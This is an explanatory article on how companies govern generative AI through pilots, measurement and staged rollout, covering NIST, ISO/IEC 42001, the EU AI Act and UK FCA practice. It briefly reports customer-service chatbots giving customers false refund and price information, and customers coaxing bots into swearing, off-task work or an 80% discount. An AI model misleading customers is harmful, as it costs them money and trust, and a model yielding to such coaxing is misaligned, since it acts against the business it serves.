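# How companies govern generative AI by testing, measuring and learning, and whether it reduces incidents

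## What is test-measure-learn governance, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Test-measure-learn governance is a way for a company to decide how it will use generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. The company tries a use on a small scale, measures what happens, and changes the system or the rules before it gives more people access. In the more traditional method, a committee reviews a proposal once, and the project launches if approved. "Test-measure-learn" describes a practice rather than a standard, although the formal frameworks from NIST, the US standards agency, and ISO, which publishes international standards, include many of the same steps.

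A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses one in its own work or products. Most companies are deployers. IAPP's *Taming generative AI* points out that they do not train their own models. Instead, they pay to use a developer's model.

Companies are responsible for the AI systems they deploy, even when they did not build them and can only partly inspect them. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement refund later, which the airline's policy did not allow. Moffatt took the airline to a tribunal. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but lost, according to the University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026). Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law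 should treat any AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, just as a company must honour a contract that an employee signs in its name.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a retailer wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about orders, deliveries and prices.

Its managers must first set their risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the company will accept. They might accept one clumsy answer in fifty but no wrong refunds. That decision shapes the guardrails, the technical limits on what the system may take in, say or do. Here the assistant can look up an order but cannot issue a refund. The company then runs a limited trial, or pilot, in which the assistant drafts replies to 2% of chats. For the first two weeks, an employee reads every draft before it goes out.

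Most of the measurements look good. Customers wait less, and the assistant hands the hard cases to staff. But in the first week an employee stops a reply that quotes the wrong price. That is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. In the third week, with nobody checking the drafts any more, a similar reply reaches a customer, who pays too much. Now the retailer has an AI incident: an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. (Definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents too.)

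The managers can widen the trial, hold it at its current size, or roll it back, which means returning to an earlier version or switching the assistant off. They decide to hold it and add a rule that the assistant may quote prices only from the live price database and must pass any price dispute to a person. If the assistant then passes a fresh set of price questions, they extend it to 10% of chats and measure again, because the new rule may cause new problems, such as too many handovers. Widening a release in steps like this, with a decision before each step, is called staged deployment.

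Companies often rush through the later steps after the public has found the fault. In July 2026 the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap sent a customer an email with a typo that made a small price rise look like a doubling. When the customer queried it, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong price. Mitchell (2026), in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*, reports that the company shut the agent down, corrected the error, traced the cause and began reconsidering what AI should do in customer support. The fault would have been hard to catch in testing, because a tester would have had to think of a customer asking about a mistake that a human had made.

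Customers in effect did the measuring for the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths. When its assistant, Olive, started talking about its "mother", customers complained and Woolworths removed the lines. The lines seem to have come from scripts written years earlier, which the system produced when a user typed something resembling a birthdate. The generative model apparently did not cause the problem, which is a reason to test the whole assistant and not only the model.

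### Why a single approval fits badly

Approving a technology once makes sense if it stays roughly the same afterwards. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI*, a briefing by van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet from a research centre at MIT, argues that traditional technology governance assumes stable technology, predictable risks and manageable demand. Generative AI fits none of these assumptions well.

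The same request can produce different results. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, had 15 models attempt the same tasks five times each, including 26 simulated customer-service tasks with refunds and booking changes. Outcomes varied even though they set the randomness control to zero wherever a model allowed it. Their score for consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 when every run ends the same way and 0 when the runs split evenly. An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. It would have an 80% chance of passing a single demonstration to a committee, but would then fail about one customer in five.

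Consistency was low across all the models. In the customer-service tasks, the most common violations were incorrect charges or refunds. The most recent models broke the rules much less often, and severe violations were rare. Two benchmarks are a narrow base of evidence, but *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a November test of very simple skills, also found uneven reliability, even on elementary prompts.

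Taken alone, this is only an argument for more testing before launch. But even a committee that ran every test fifty times couldn't list everything people will try.

Schneider, Abraham and Meske, in *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies*, describe the scope of governance as "endogenous to use", meaning that it depends on how people use the system. A company can assess a conventional AI system for the fixed job it does. With generative AI, users change what the system does, and how risky it is, by what they type and which documents they attach. An employee may use the same tool to polish a marketing text and to draft a patent application, and the second task could leak a valuable secret.

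Customers are at least as inventive as staff. In March 2026 people got Chipotle's support agent to answer coding questions. A customer of the delivery firm DPD got its chatbot to swear and to write a poem criticising the company. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a customer who, according to a social media post, spent an hour talking a small British shop's chatbot into an 80% discount, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the shop cancelled. Companies can easily test for each of these problems once somebody has caused it, which is nearly the whole argument for learning from use.

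The model itself may also change after the approval. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine model providers disclose about changes to models already in service. DeepSeek, for example, used a single model name for ten successive releases over nineteen months. Five of the nine document a way for customers to pin a fixed version, but providers may retire a model in less than a year. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the published safety tests. A committee that relied on those tests therefore cannot independently check whether they still apply.

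The best figure for how often models change without notice comes from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), which checked 189 endpoints (the addresses at which software reaches a model) every hour for more than four months. It lists 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints, nearly all involving open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and host. The method detects shifts in the probabilities a model assigns to words, which don't necessarily make its answers worse. But deployers can't tell in advance which updates will matter to them. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they treat a model update like any other change to software they depend on, by running a set of tests and blocking the update if it fails them.

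Some uses of AI never reach a committee. Shadow AI, the use of AI tools by employees without the organisation's approval, began early, when people wrote emails and code in ChatGPT before their employers had a policy. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people, published by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, in which more than 44% reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules. The figure is self-reported, and breaking a rule doesn't necessarily cause harm. But it suggests that a company that relies only on an approval process controls much less of its AI use than it thinks.

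A strict process can even increase unsanctioned use. Van der Meulen and colleagues interviewed seventeen leaders at a financial firm they call FinCo, which had responded to unsanctioned use with a comprehensive policy and a set of review committees. The policy took close to a year to write and was out of date by the time it was finished. One low-risk prototype, which involved no sensitive data, waited six months for approval. Employees needed sign-off from both the legal team and a committee to use an internal tool the firm had built for safe experiments. Frustrated teams went back to unsanctioned tools, and shadow AI spread further than before. The evidence comes from interviews at one firm, but the explanation is plausible.

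### Where the idea comes from

The loop is much older than AI. In the 1930s Walter Shewhart, a statistician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described factory quality control as a cycle of specifying a product, making it, inspecting it, and using the inspection to improve the specification. W. Edwards Deming taught a version of this in Japan in 1950, and Japanese quality managers turned it into the plan-do-check-act cycle, which managers still learn.

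Software companies contributed two techniques. In a gradual release, engineers give a new version to a small share of users and withdraw it if errors rise. In a controlled experiment, or A/B test, they randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare the results. The two are easy to confuse, but only the experiment gives a fair comparison. If the retailer's assistant handles 2% of chats and those happen to be the easy ones, it will look better than the staff even if it is no better at the job.

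AI laboratories came to the idea because they worried about misuse. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, so that it could study the smaller models before deciding whether to release the larger ones. It described the process in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). This kind of staged release depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 by first offering hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the model's files leaked within 12 days.

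OpenAI later made "iterative deployment" a principle. *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) argues that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so a developer should release systems gradually to a broadening group and improve them along the way. This fits OpenAI's report that, over two years of selling access to its models, misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. *How we think about safety and alignment* goes further, claiming that if AI progress is continuous, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

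That conclusion suits a company that sells access to its models, though it may still be right. The more serious problem is that learning from real use exposes people to faults before the company knows about them. Iterative deployment is easiest to defend where the faults are small and reversible, as a wrong price usually is.

A deployer also benefits less from testing, measuring and learning than a laboratory does. OpenAI sees misuse across all its customers and can retrain the model, while the retailer sees only its own chats and can change its instructions, guardrails and rules, or switch suppliers.

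### Two claims to keep apart

People who recommend this kind of governance tend to claim that it helps companies adopt AI, with quicker decisions and more uses that reach customers, and that it also reduces harm. Schneider and colleagues treat both as the core purpose of AI governance. Both are reasonable aims, but showing that governance achieves them requires different evidence for each. For example, the time a company takes to approve a project is evidence about adoption, but almost none about harm.

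The figures in van der Meulen and colleagues' briefing show how easily the two are confused. In earlier research from the same centre, organisations with well-developed "minimum viable policy", meaning a few firm principles in place of detailed rules, halved the time they took over complex decisions. Their teams also spotted new opportunities at three times the rate of their peers. This gives the adoption claim some support, but the research concerned decision-making in general, and organisations that write good policies may be better run in other ways. Neither figure measures harm. Schneider and colleagues predict that risk management "should also benefit" from good governance.

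Easier adoption could plausibly prevent some harm if quick approvals draw employees away from unsanctioned tools and towards ones the company can monitor. FinCo's experience fits this explanation, but the briefing describes where the unsanctioned use went and does not count any leaks or losses that followed.

A company can also lower its assistant's error rate and still mislead more customers. Suppose the retailer's assistant handles 1,000 chats a week during the pilot and misquotes a price in 1% of them, misleading ten customers a week. The new rule cuts the error rate to 0.2%, so the managers expand the assistant to 50,000 chats a week, and it now misleads 100 customers a week. Whether the company has reduced harm depends on who would have answered those chats otherwise, and how often they would have got the price wrong.

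## Which frameworks and rules do companies draw on?

NIST and ISO offer frameworks that any company may adopt. The EU has passed a law that will bind companies using AI for certain sensitive purposes, and financial regulators mostly apply rules they wrote before generative AI arrived. None of these sets a maximum number of misled customers. They mainly call for a company to set its own limit, check whether it is staying within it, and act when it isn't.

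### NIST's voluntary framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, divides managing AI risk into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and who is responsible for what. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing for those risks and tracking them, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. Governing is part of the other three functions, and companies are supposed to return to mapping as they learn more.

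Before release, the retailer would write down its risk appetite, test the assistant in conditions like those it will face, and decide whether it works well enough to go ahead. During use, staff would monitor it and collect complaints. NIST also wants named people to be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways the company didn't intend. After a failure, the company should record what happened, recover, and inform the people affected. The retailer changed its rule about prices, but it also needed to contact the customer who had paid too much.

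In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, which applies the four functions to twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. One is "confabulation", NIST's word for false output presented confidently, such as a wrong price. Others include leaks of personal data and faults in components bought from suppliers. The profile suggests more than 200 actions. It also warns that existing pre-release tests may be inadequate or may not match the setting in which people will use the system, which is a good reason to keep measuring after launch. But 200 suggestions are a lot for a small firm, and one that prefers minimum viable governance has to pick the few that matter to it.

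NIST's framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't certify anyone, so "aligned with NIST" is a company's own claim. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 still gives the framework some legal weight. Under that law, a company has a defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the framework's Generative AI Profile. This rewards companies for looking for their own faults, which they otherwise have some reason to avoid doing.

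### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. The system follows the plan-do-check-act cycle.

In the planning stage, a company decides which parts of its business the system covers, assesses the risks, and considers how its AI could affect individuals and society. An annex lists 38 controls, including testing, event logs and plans for telling users about incidents. A company may leave some out but must justify doing so. The company then carries out the plan, monitors the results, audits itself, and has senior managers review the system. When it finds a "nonconformity", it must correct the problem, look for the cause, check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere, and later check whether the fix worked.

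A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement, which is different from a harm. If the retailer's procedure accepts wrong prices in 0.2% of chats and the assistant stays within that limit, a customer who overpays has suffered an AI incident, but the company may still have conformed. If a manager skips a quarterly review, that is a nonconformity even if nobody is worse off.

ISO writes the standard but doesn't issue certificates. A company that wants one pays an independent certification body, whose auditors first check whether the company's documents are in order. They then visit, interview staff and sample records to see whether staff follow those documents. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Certification is voluntary unless a large customer requires it in a contract.

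### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding law. It places most of its duties on "providers", roughly the developers, and fewer on deployers. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that companies use to screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The retailer's assistant wouldn't normally count as high-risk, so the Act mainly requires that customers know they are dealing with a machine.

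That could change if the retailer used the same general-purpose model to rank job applicants. The system would then be high-risk, and the retailer could take on a provider's duties because it had changed the system's purpose. Deployers therefore need to know what their staff use AI for, which shadow AI makes difficult.

Before release, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, and show that it meets the Act's requirements. Deployers must appoint competent people to oversee the system. Some deployers, including banks that score borrowers, must also assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The Act also lets a provider pilot a hiring or credit system in real conditions before putting it on the market, but generally for no more than six months at first, with participants' informed consent, and only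 if the provider can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

Once the system is in use, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, under a written plan. Some of these data can come from deployers. One weakness of a deployer's own loop is that the company sees only its own cases, and contributing to a larger record could help with this.

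Article 73 covers what happens after a serious incident. The provider must report it to the national authority as soon as it establishes a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within a fixed time of learning about the incident:

- 2 days for a widespread infringement, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

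Providers can send an incomplete report first and fill it in later. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities. The provider must also investigate the incident. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, so engineers will have to preserve evidence before they patch a fault.

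A "serious" incident involves death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption to infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. This excludes near misses and most of what goes wrong with a customer assistant, such as quoting a wrong price. Even when companies begin filing these reports, they will show little about whether ordinary errors are becoming rarer.

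The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Companies that follow the rules today are preparing for requirements that don't yet apply.

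### Finance as a detailed case

Banks were testing and monitoring models long before generative AI. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on "model risk", the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. Under the guidance, people who didn't build the model were to check it before use, and the bank was then to monitor it and compare its predictions with what happened.

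This works well for a model that predicts loan defaults, because the bank eventually learns who defaulted. An assistant that answers open-ended questions has no single outcome to check its answers against. In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a shorter, more flexible version, which is not binding. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. Banks are expected to rely on their general risk management for those, so they have much less detailed advice for checking a chatbot than for checking a conventional credit model.

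Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, has written no special rules for AI. Instead, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, existing rules apply. The most important are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes senior managers personally accountable for their areas. According to WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), firms risk enforcement if AI unfairly disadvantages some groups of customers or leads to systematically poor outcomes, and they can't use the fact that nobody can explain the model as an excuse.

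#### AI Live Testing

The FCA also helps firms run something close to a test-measure-learn loop through AI Live Testing. Firms ready to use an AI system in real markets get advice from the regulator and from Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. The FCA (2025) received 67 responses to its consultation on the idea, and it plans to explore "output-driven validation", or judging a system by its results. This suits companies that buy models, because they usually can't see inside them.

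In its feedback statement (2025), the FCA planned two cohorts of roughly five to ten firms each, with work on the first beginning in October 2025. It chose seven firms for the first cohort: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Many of their applications deal directly with the public, for example by helping people resolve debts, giving financial advice or handling complaints.

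The FCA (2026) then named eight more: Aereve, Coadjute, Barclays, Experian, GoCardless, UBS, Palindrome and Lloyds Banking Group, again through Scottish Widows. They started testing in April 2026 and are due to finish by the end of the year. Some are trying AI that makes payments on a customer's behalf, and others are using it to detect money laundering or help people understand their credit scores. A wrong payment is harder to undo than a poor answer, so AI that makes payments needs a quite different pilot from AI that answers questions.

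The FCA will publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. It should be useful, but it may provide little evidence about harm. Firms applied to take part and the FCA selected them, so they are probably more careful, or at least better prepared, than the average firm. There are also only fourteen of them, counting Scottish Widows once. One of the FCA's aims is to "give firms the confidence to deploy AI systems", which the scheme could achieve without preventing any incidents.

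#### What the FCA counts as good and poor practice

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (19 October 2026) gathers examples of good practice and areas for improvement from its supervision, its contact with industry and schemes such as AI Live Testing. The regulator is therefore sharing lessons from AI Live Testing before it has evaluated the scheme, which seems fine for lessons that make sense on their own. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, meaning a firm's ability to keep services running when something breaks.

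One of the practices is to test results across different groups of customers, because an average can hide a high error rate in one group. For example, if an insurer's assistant misleads 100 of 10,000 customers, the average error rate is 1%. But if 1,000 of the 10,000 are vulnerable and 55 of them are misled, the rate is 5.5% for vulnerable customers and 0.5% for everyone else.

Other examples concern who is responsible for an AI system and how a firm prepares for disruptions, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Firms also remain responsible for AI they buy from others. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the FCA's concern that firms depend too heavily on their suppliers. For instance, a bank that uses one provider's model to handle complaints needs another way to answer them if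 the model goes down.

Grice (2026) reports in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave a speech on the same day criticising firms for building tools that meet no defined need, shut out vulnerable consumers, or can do less than the firm claims. A firm could catch the first of these problems before writing any code. Some firms do better, using AI to direct customers to a person depending on how serious their complaint is.

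Rusu also said that major incident reporting should cover significant AI failures and near misses. This goes further than Article 73 of the EU AI Act. Regulators could learn more from this, because near misses reveal faults before anyone gets hurt. But firms with good monitoring would report more near misses, and might look worse than firms with poor monitoring.

The examples add no new requirements, as EconoTimes notes, but they will probably matter anyway. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, predicted before they appeared that they would influence the questions supervisors ask. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their AI uses with the examples and have evidence ready. Rundle (2026), a lawyer at BCLP, argues that the paper sheds little light on what the FCA expects. His complaint is partly fair, although law firms earn money from this uncertainty. "Test across customer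 groups" is sound advice, but a firm must still decide how large a gap between groups it can defend.

Regulators continue to issue guidance. In November 2026 the FCA set out expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, published 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions to consider (Hodge, *Financial Stability Board sets out 12 'sound practices'*, 2026).

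| Framework | Before release | During use | After a failure | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework and profile | Map risks, test, decide whether to proceed | Monitor, collect feedback | Switch off if needed, recover, inform people affected | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assess risks and impacts, choose controls | Monitor, audit, review | Correct, find the cause, check the fix | No, unless a contract requires it |
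| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Test against set thresholds, arrange oversight | Monitor, keep logs | Report serious incidents in 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FCA rules and examples | Define the need, test across customer groups | Check customer outcomes | Keep services running; FCA wants major AI failures and near misses reported | Existing rules yes, examples no |
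| US model risk guidance | Independent check of the model | Monitor, compare predictions with outcomes | Adjust, limit or replace the model | No, and it excludes generative AI |

### How many companies say they use a framework

Few companies say publicly which framework they follow. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company, collects what companies disclose about AI in a project with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. It analysed about 3,000 companies and found that fewer than half disclosed an AI strategy, and only a small minority named a governance framework they follow.

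These data measure what companies disclose, which may differ greatly from what they do, since a company can use NIST's framework every day without mentioning it in an annual report, or mention it and do very little. The foundation's parent company also sells legal and compliance products, although that doesn't give the charity an obvious reason to find low numbers. The safest conclusion is that outsiders can't tell what most companies do, which makes it hard to study whether the frameworks work.

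### What a certificate shows

An ISO certificate is better evidence than a statement in an annual report because outside auditors have checked that the company assesses risks, that managers hold the required reviews, and that staff follow up on problems. A company with no process at all would struggle to learn from its mistakes, and one that has to look for the cause of each failure will presumably find some causes it would otherwise have missed.

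But the auditors certify the process, not how often the assistant is right. Two retailers whose assistants misquote prices in 0.2% and 2% of chats could both hold the certificate, provided that each had assessed the risk, accepted it and followed its own procedures. The certificate may also cover only one division or product. Alignment with NIST's framework is even weaker evidence, because a company can declare it without letting anyone check.

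Comparing the incident records of certified and uncertified companies would not reliably show whether certification reduces incidents. Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, and they would probably have fewer incidents even without it. They may also keep better logs and so report more incidents, which is known as detection bias. These effects push in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Researchers have also matched past incidents to controls in the frameworks, but a control that matches a failure might not have prevented it. A customer choosing between two certified suppliers would learn more from their error rates, the size of their trials and their incident logs than from their certificates.

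## How do companies weigh risk against reward when they approve a use?

Companies, not NIST or ISO, decide whether a particular use of AI is worth its risks, usually one use at a time and mostly out of public view. *AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024) gives a good general description of how they decide, based on input from more than 60 companies. The companies took part anonymously, which probably made them franker. Many belong to the Future of Privacy Forum, the non-profit that published the report, so they may take governance more seriously than most companies do.

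### From request to decision

Every project has a sponsor, the manager who wants it and will get the credit if it works. For the retailer's assistant, that might be the head of customer service. The sponsor's team fills in an intake form covering the business goal, what the system can and can't do, the data behind the model, who will use it, and whom its answers could affect. Most companies also consider unintended uses, and the retailer should expect some customers to try to talk the assistant into a discount.

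The questions about the model are the hardest to answer because the retailer didn't build it. The developer may keep the answers secret, and the salesperson may not know them. Some companies save time by asking well-known suppliers fewer questions, but those suppliers' models can still misquote a price.

Reviewers then put the use in a risk tier, typically high, medium or low. An assistant that issues refunds on its own might be high-risk for the retailer, while one that only looks up orders might be medium. Reviewers start with the inherent risk, the risk without safeguards, and then estimate the residual risk, what remains with them in place. If the residual risk falls within the company's risk appetite, the project can go ahead.

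The law sets the risk tier for some uses, as EU law does for hiring and credit, and companies add their own categories. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), for example, takes special care with uses that may involve children, according to *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025). A company can also accept more of one kind of risk than another. One told Berrick that it would not tolerate any cybersecurity risk but would accept some risk in lending to teenagers.

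A use's risk tier usually determines who decides whether to approve it. At Mastercard, a central team screens AI projects and sends anything potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders, co-chaired by the chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer. BCG has a similar council. In spring 2024, IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, surveyed more than 670 people for the same report, and only 39% said their organisation had an AI governance committee.

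Approval often comes with conditions, such as human review, limits on what the system may do, or rules for handling data. The retailer's ban on refunds and its 2% limit on chats were two such conditions. BCG records the required guardrails in a tool it built for this and updates them as a project develops. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS runs approved outside models on its own platform, where it controls the data.

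Limits on authority matter most for AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders by the consultancy EY and the research firm Oxford Economics. In it, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

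Finally, the company should set a date for the next review. Otherwise, approval for a small trial can end up being treated as approval for every later use that grows out of it. Many of Berrick's companies assess a system several times, such as at the design stage, before launch, and after a significant change. The retailer might review its pilot after four weeks, or sooner if the supplier updates the model.

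These descriptions show what companies say they do. Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, co-wrote the report that contains the Mastercard, BCG and TELUS cases. None of the three cases gives incident counts from before and after the company introduced its governance.

### Why the two sides are hard to compare

A sponsor can usually put a number on the reward. The retailer's head of customer service might promise to halve waiting times and save £400,000 a year. For the risk, a reviewer might write "may give customers wrong information" and tick "medium" on the form.

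A common formula for risk multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its severity, but companies told Berrick that they struggle to estimate the likelihood because they can't foresee how people will use a general-purpose model. Some harms, such as answers that stereotype people, have no agreed measure. As a result, companies often can't tell whether the risk that remains after safeguards (residual risk) is within the level they are willing to accept (risk appetite).

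The gains and harms also tend to fall on different people. The retailer keeps any money the assistant saves, but if the assistant quotes too high a price, the customer overpays and the retailer earns slightly more unless the customer complains. Many companies told Berrick that they also use AI assessments to protect the business, for instance from leaks of its intellectual property. That is reasonable, but a use that poses little risk to the company may be riskier for its customers.

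Timing also favours the sponsor. Savings can appear in the next quarter's accounts, while a rejected job applicant may never suspect discrimination, or may take years to prove it, by which time the sponsor may have changed jobs.

Senior managers can make approval even more likely. Berrick reports that when risk managers call a use very risky, leaders may push back and ask them to focus on managing the risk instead. Sometimes the leaders are right, since a good safeguard can make a useful project safe enough to pursue. But if reviewers may only suggest safeguards, they can't conclude that a project isn't worth doing.

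Reviewers have the opposite bias, toward caution. People will blame them if they approve a project that goes wrong, but hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when they turn one down. A committee can therefore be too cautious even when each member is behaving sensibly.

### What happened at FinCo

Weighing risk against reward can go wrong, as it did at FinCo, a financial firm whose strict process drove employees back to unsanctioned tools. Van der Meulen and colleagues, who use FinCo as a pseudonym, conducted interviews at the firm in 2025.

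When generative AI became widely available in late 2022, FinCo's employees began using unapproved tools to draft messages to clients, summarise reports and write marketing copy. Executives were alarmed because a leak of client data could be disastrous for a financial firm.

Staff from FinCo's data, IT and ethics units wrote a set of principles, one of which ruled out automated decision-making. The board asked for a company-wide AI policy, which involved hundreds of people and took nearly a year. FinCo also set up regional committees that met monthly to review low- and medium-risk proposals, and a corporate committee that met quarterly to review high-risk ones. The firm built FinGPT for experiments, an internal tool that gave employees access to approved models. It blocked outbound internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal information.

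A year later, innovation at FinCo had almost stopped, even though the system seemed well designed, with risk tiers, senior reviewers and a safe place to try things out.

Monthly committee meetings account for only about two weeks of the six months that a low-risk prototype waited, since that is the average wait for a proposal that arrives at a random time. The committees also had more proposals than they could handle, and low-risk requests moved no faster than high-risk ones. The risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams outside the committees each applied their own criteria, and nobody coordinated them. People focused on risk consistently outnumbered people arguing for new opportunities on the committees.

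FinCo's worst mistake was probably to make employees go through its slowest approval process to use FinGPT, its safest tool. The two required sign-offs pushed them towards tools with none of FinGPT's protections. AI suppliers also began pitching directly to business leaders who couldn't get their projects through the official route. As shadow AI spread, the board ordered an urgent redesign.

### Minimum viable governance

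Van der Meulen and colleagues propose "minimum viable governance", the least governance that still manages risk effectively and leaves room to pursue opportunities.

Governance should first be "structurally agile", meaning that a company can add, change or drop rules as it learns. Another highly regulated organisation in their research did this with three tiers. Teams filled in a simple intake form, which reviewers could handle without waiting for a meeting, and the answers determined the route. The retailer could copy the arrangement like this:

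| Tier | Route at the organisation studied | Possible use at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The team goes ahead with approved tools | Drafting product descriptions that an editor checks |
| Middle | The team uses a self-service platform with controls already set | An assistant that looks up orders and drafts replies |
| High | A committee reviews the proposal in full | Ranking job applicants |

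The organisation also required "look back" reviews to check whether a project's risk level had changed. One leader spoke of returning in twelve months "if this initiative really grows legs". These reviews matter because a drafting tool for one team can become the way the whole company writes to customers without anyone proposing it.

The second characteristic is "trustworthy by design", which means the company builds controls into its tools so that employees don't need to ask permission each time. One healthcare organisation routes all its model traffic through software that logs every interaction, checks answers for false statements and filters out policy violations. Its reviewers can then spend less time approving requests and more time looking at what people do.

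Governance should also be "integrated end-to-end", so that a project team doesn't have to answer five questionnaires from five departments. A second financial firm put a risk officer on the project team from the first day, and the team later passed a full audit with no findings.

Lastly, companies with "opportunity-sensitive" governance consider what they would lose by doing nothing. Some organisations ask teams to write a proposal as if there were no restrictions, then have legal and compliance staff identify the restrictions that really apply. Van der Meulen and colleagues also suggest tracking how long decisions take alongside the number of incidents.

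Those two measures help mark the upper and lower limits of governance. A company has too much when governance impedes innovation more than it reduces risk, and the warning signs are growing shadow AI and longer waits for decisions. More incidents, or gaps in the records an auditor would need, are signs that a company has too little governance and faces unacceptable risk.

### How good is the evidence for it?

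The proposal is sensible, but the evidence for it is mostly about speed and adoption. Van der Meulen and colleagues don't report a measured fall in incidents at any organisation or say how FinCo's redesign turned out, and their examples of better practice come from other organisations. A clean audit is encouraging, but neither an audit nor an ISO certificate is evidence of fewer wrong answers.

At FinCo, the prototype that waited six months was low-risk and FinGPT was a tool for safe experiments, so lighter review would surely have been better for both. But nothing in the case shows that the quarterly committee was wrong to take its time over high-risk proposals.

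The warning signs can also be misleading. Incidents may seem to rise only because a company has started logging every conversation (detection bias). Shadow AI is inherently hard to count, so a company with poor monitoring may believe it has none.

Three-tier routing depends on sponsors rating risk honestly, but a sponsor who knows that "high" means months of waiting has a reason to write "low". A company could deal with this by checking a random sample of the low-risk forms each month. A review after twelve months also seems too late on its own. If the retailer's supplier updated its model as often as DeepSeek has, the supplier would release about six new versions between reviews.

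*The Governance of Generative AI*, by Jewer, Levallet and Chan, may provide more evidence. It examines which combinations of governance mechanisms help or hinder two Fortune 500 companies. That would test the idea beyond FinCo, but two companies are too few to show much about incidents, which are rare under a strict definition.

### The pressure for speed

FinCo had too much review, but many companies have too little. EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports on a January and February poll of 500 business leaders at US technology companies with at least 5,000 employees. Of these leaders, 85% said their company put speed to market and "iterative innovation" first and managed regulatory and ethical risks along the way. The other 15% said theirs put "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment" first.

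The 85% figure is less worrying than it sounds, because few companies would choose an answer that calls for "exhaustive" vetting and "total" alignment, and the popular answer comes close to describing test-measure-learn governance. A company that runs careful pilots could honestly give the same answer as one that launches products without careful testing.

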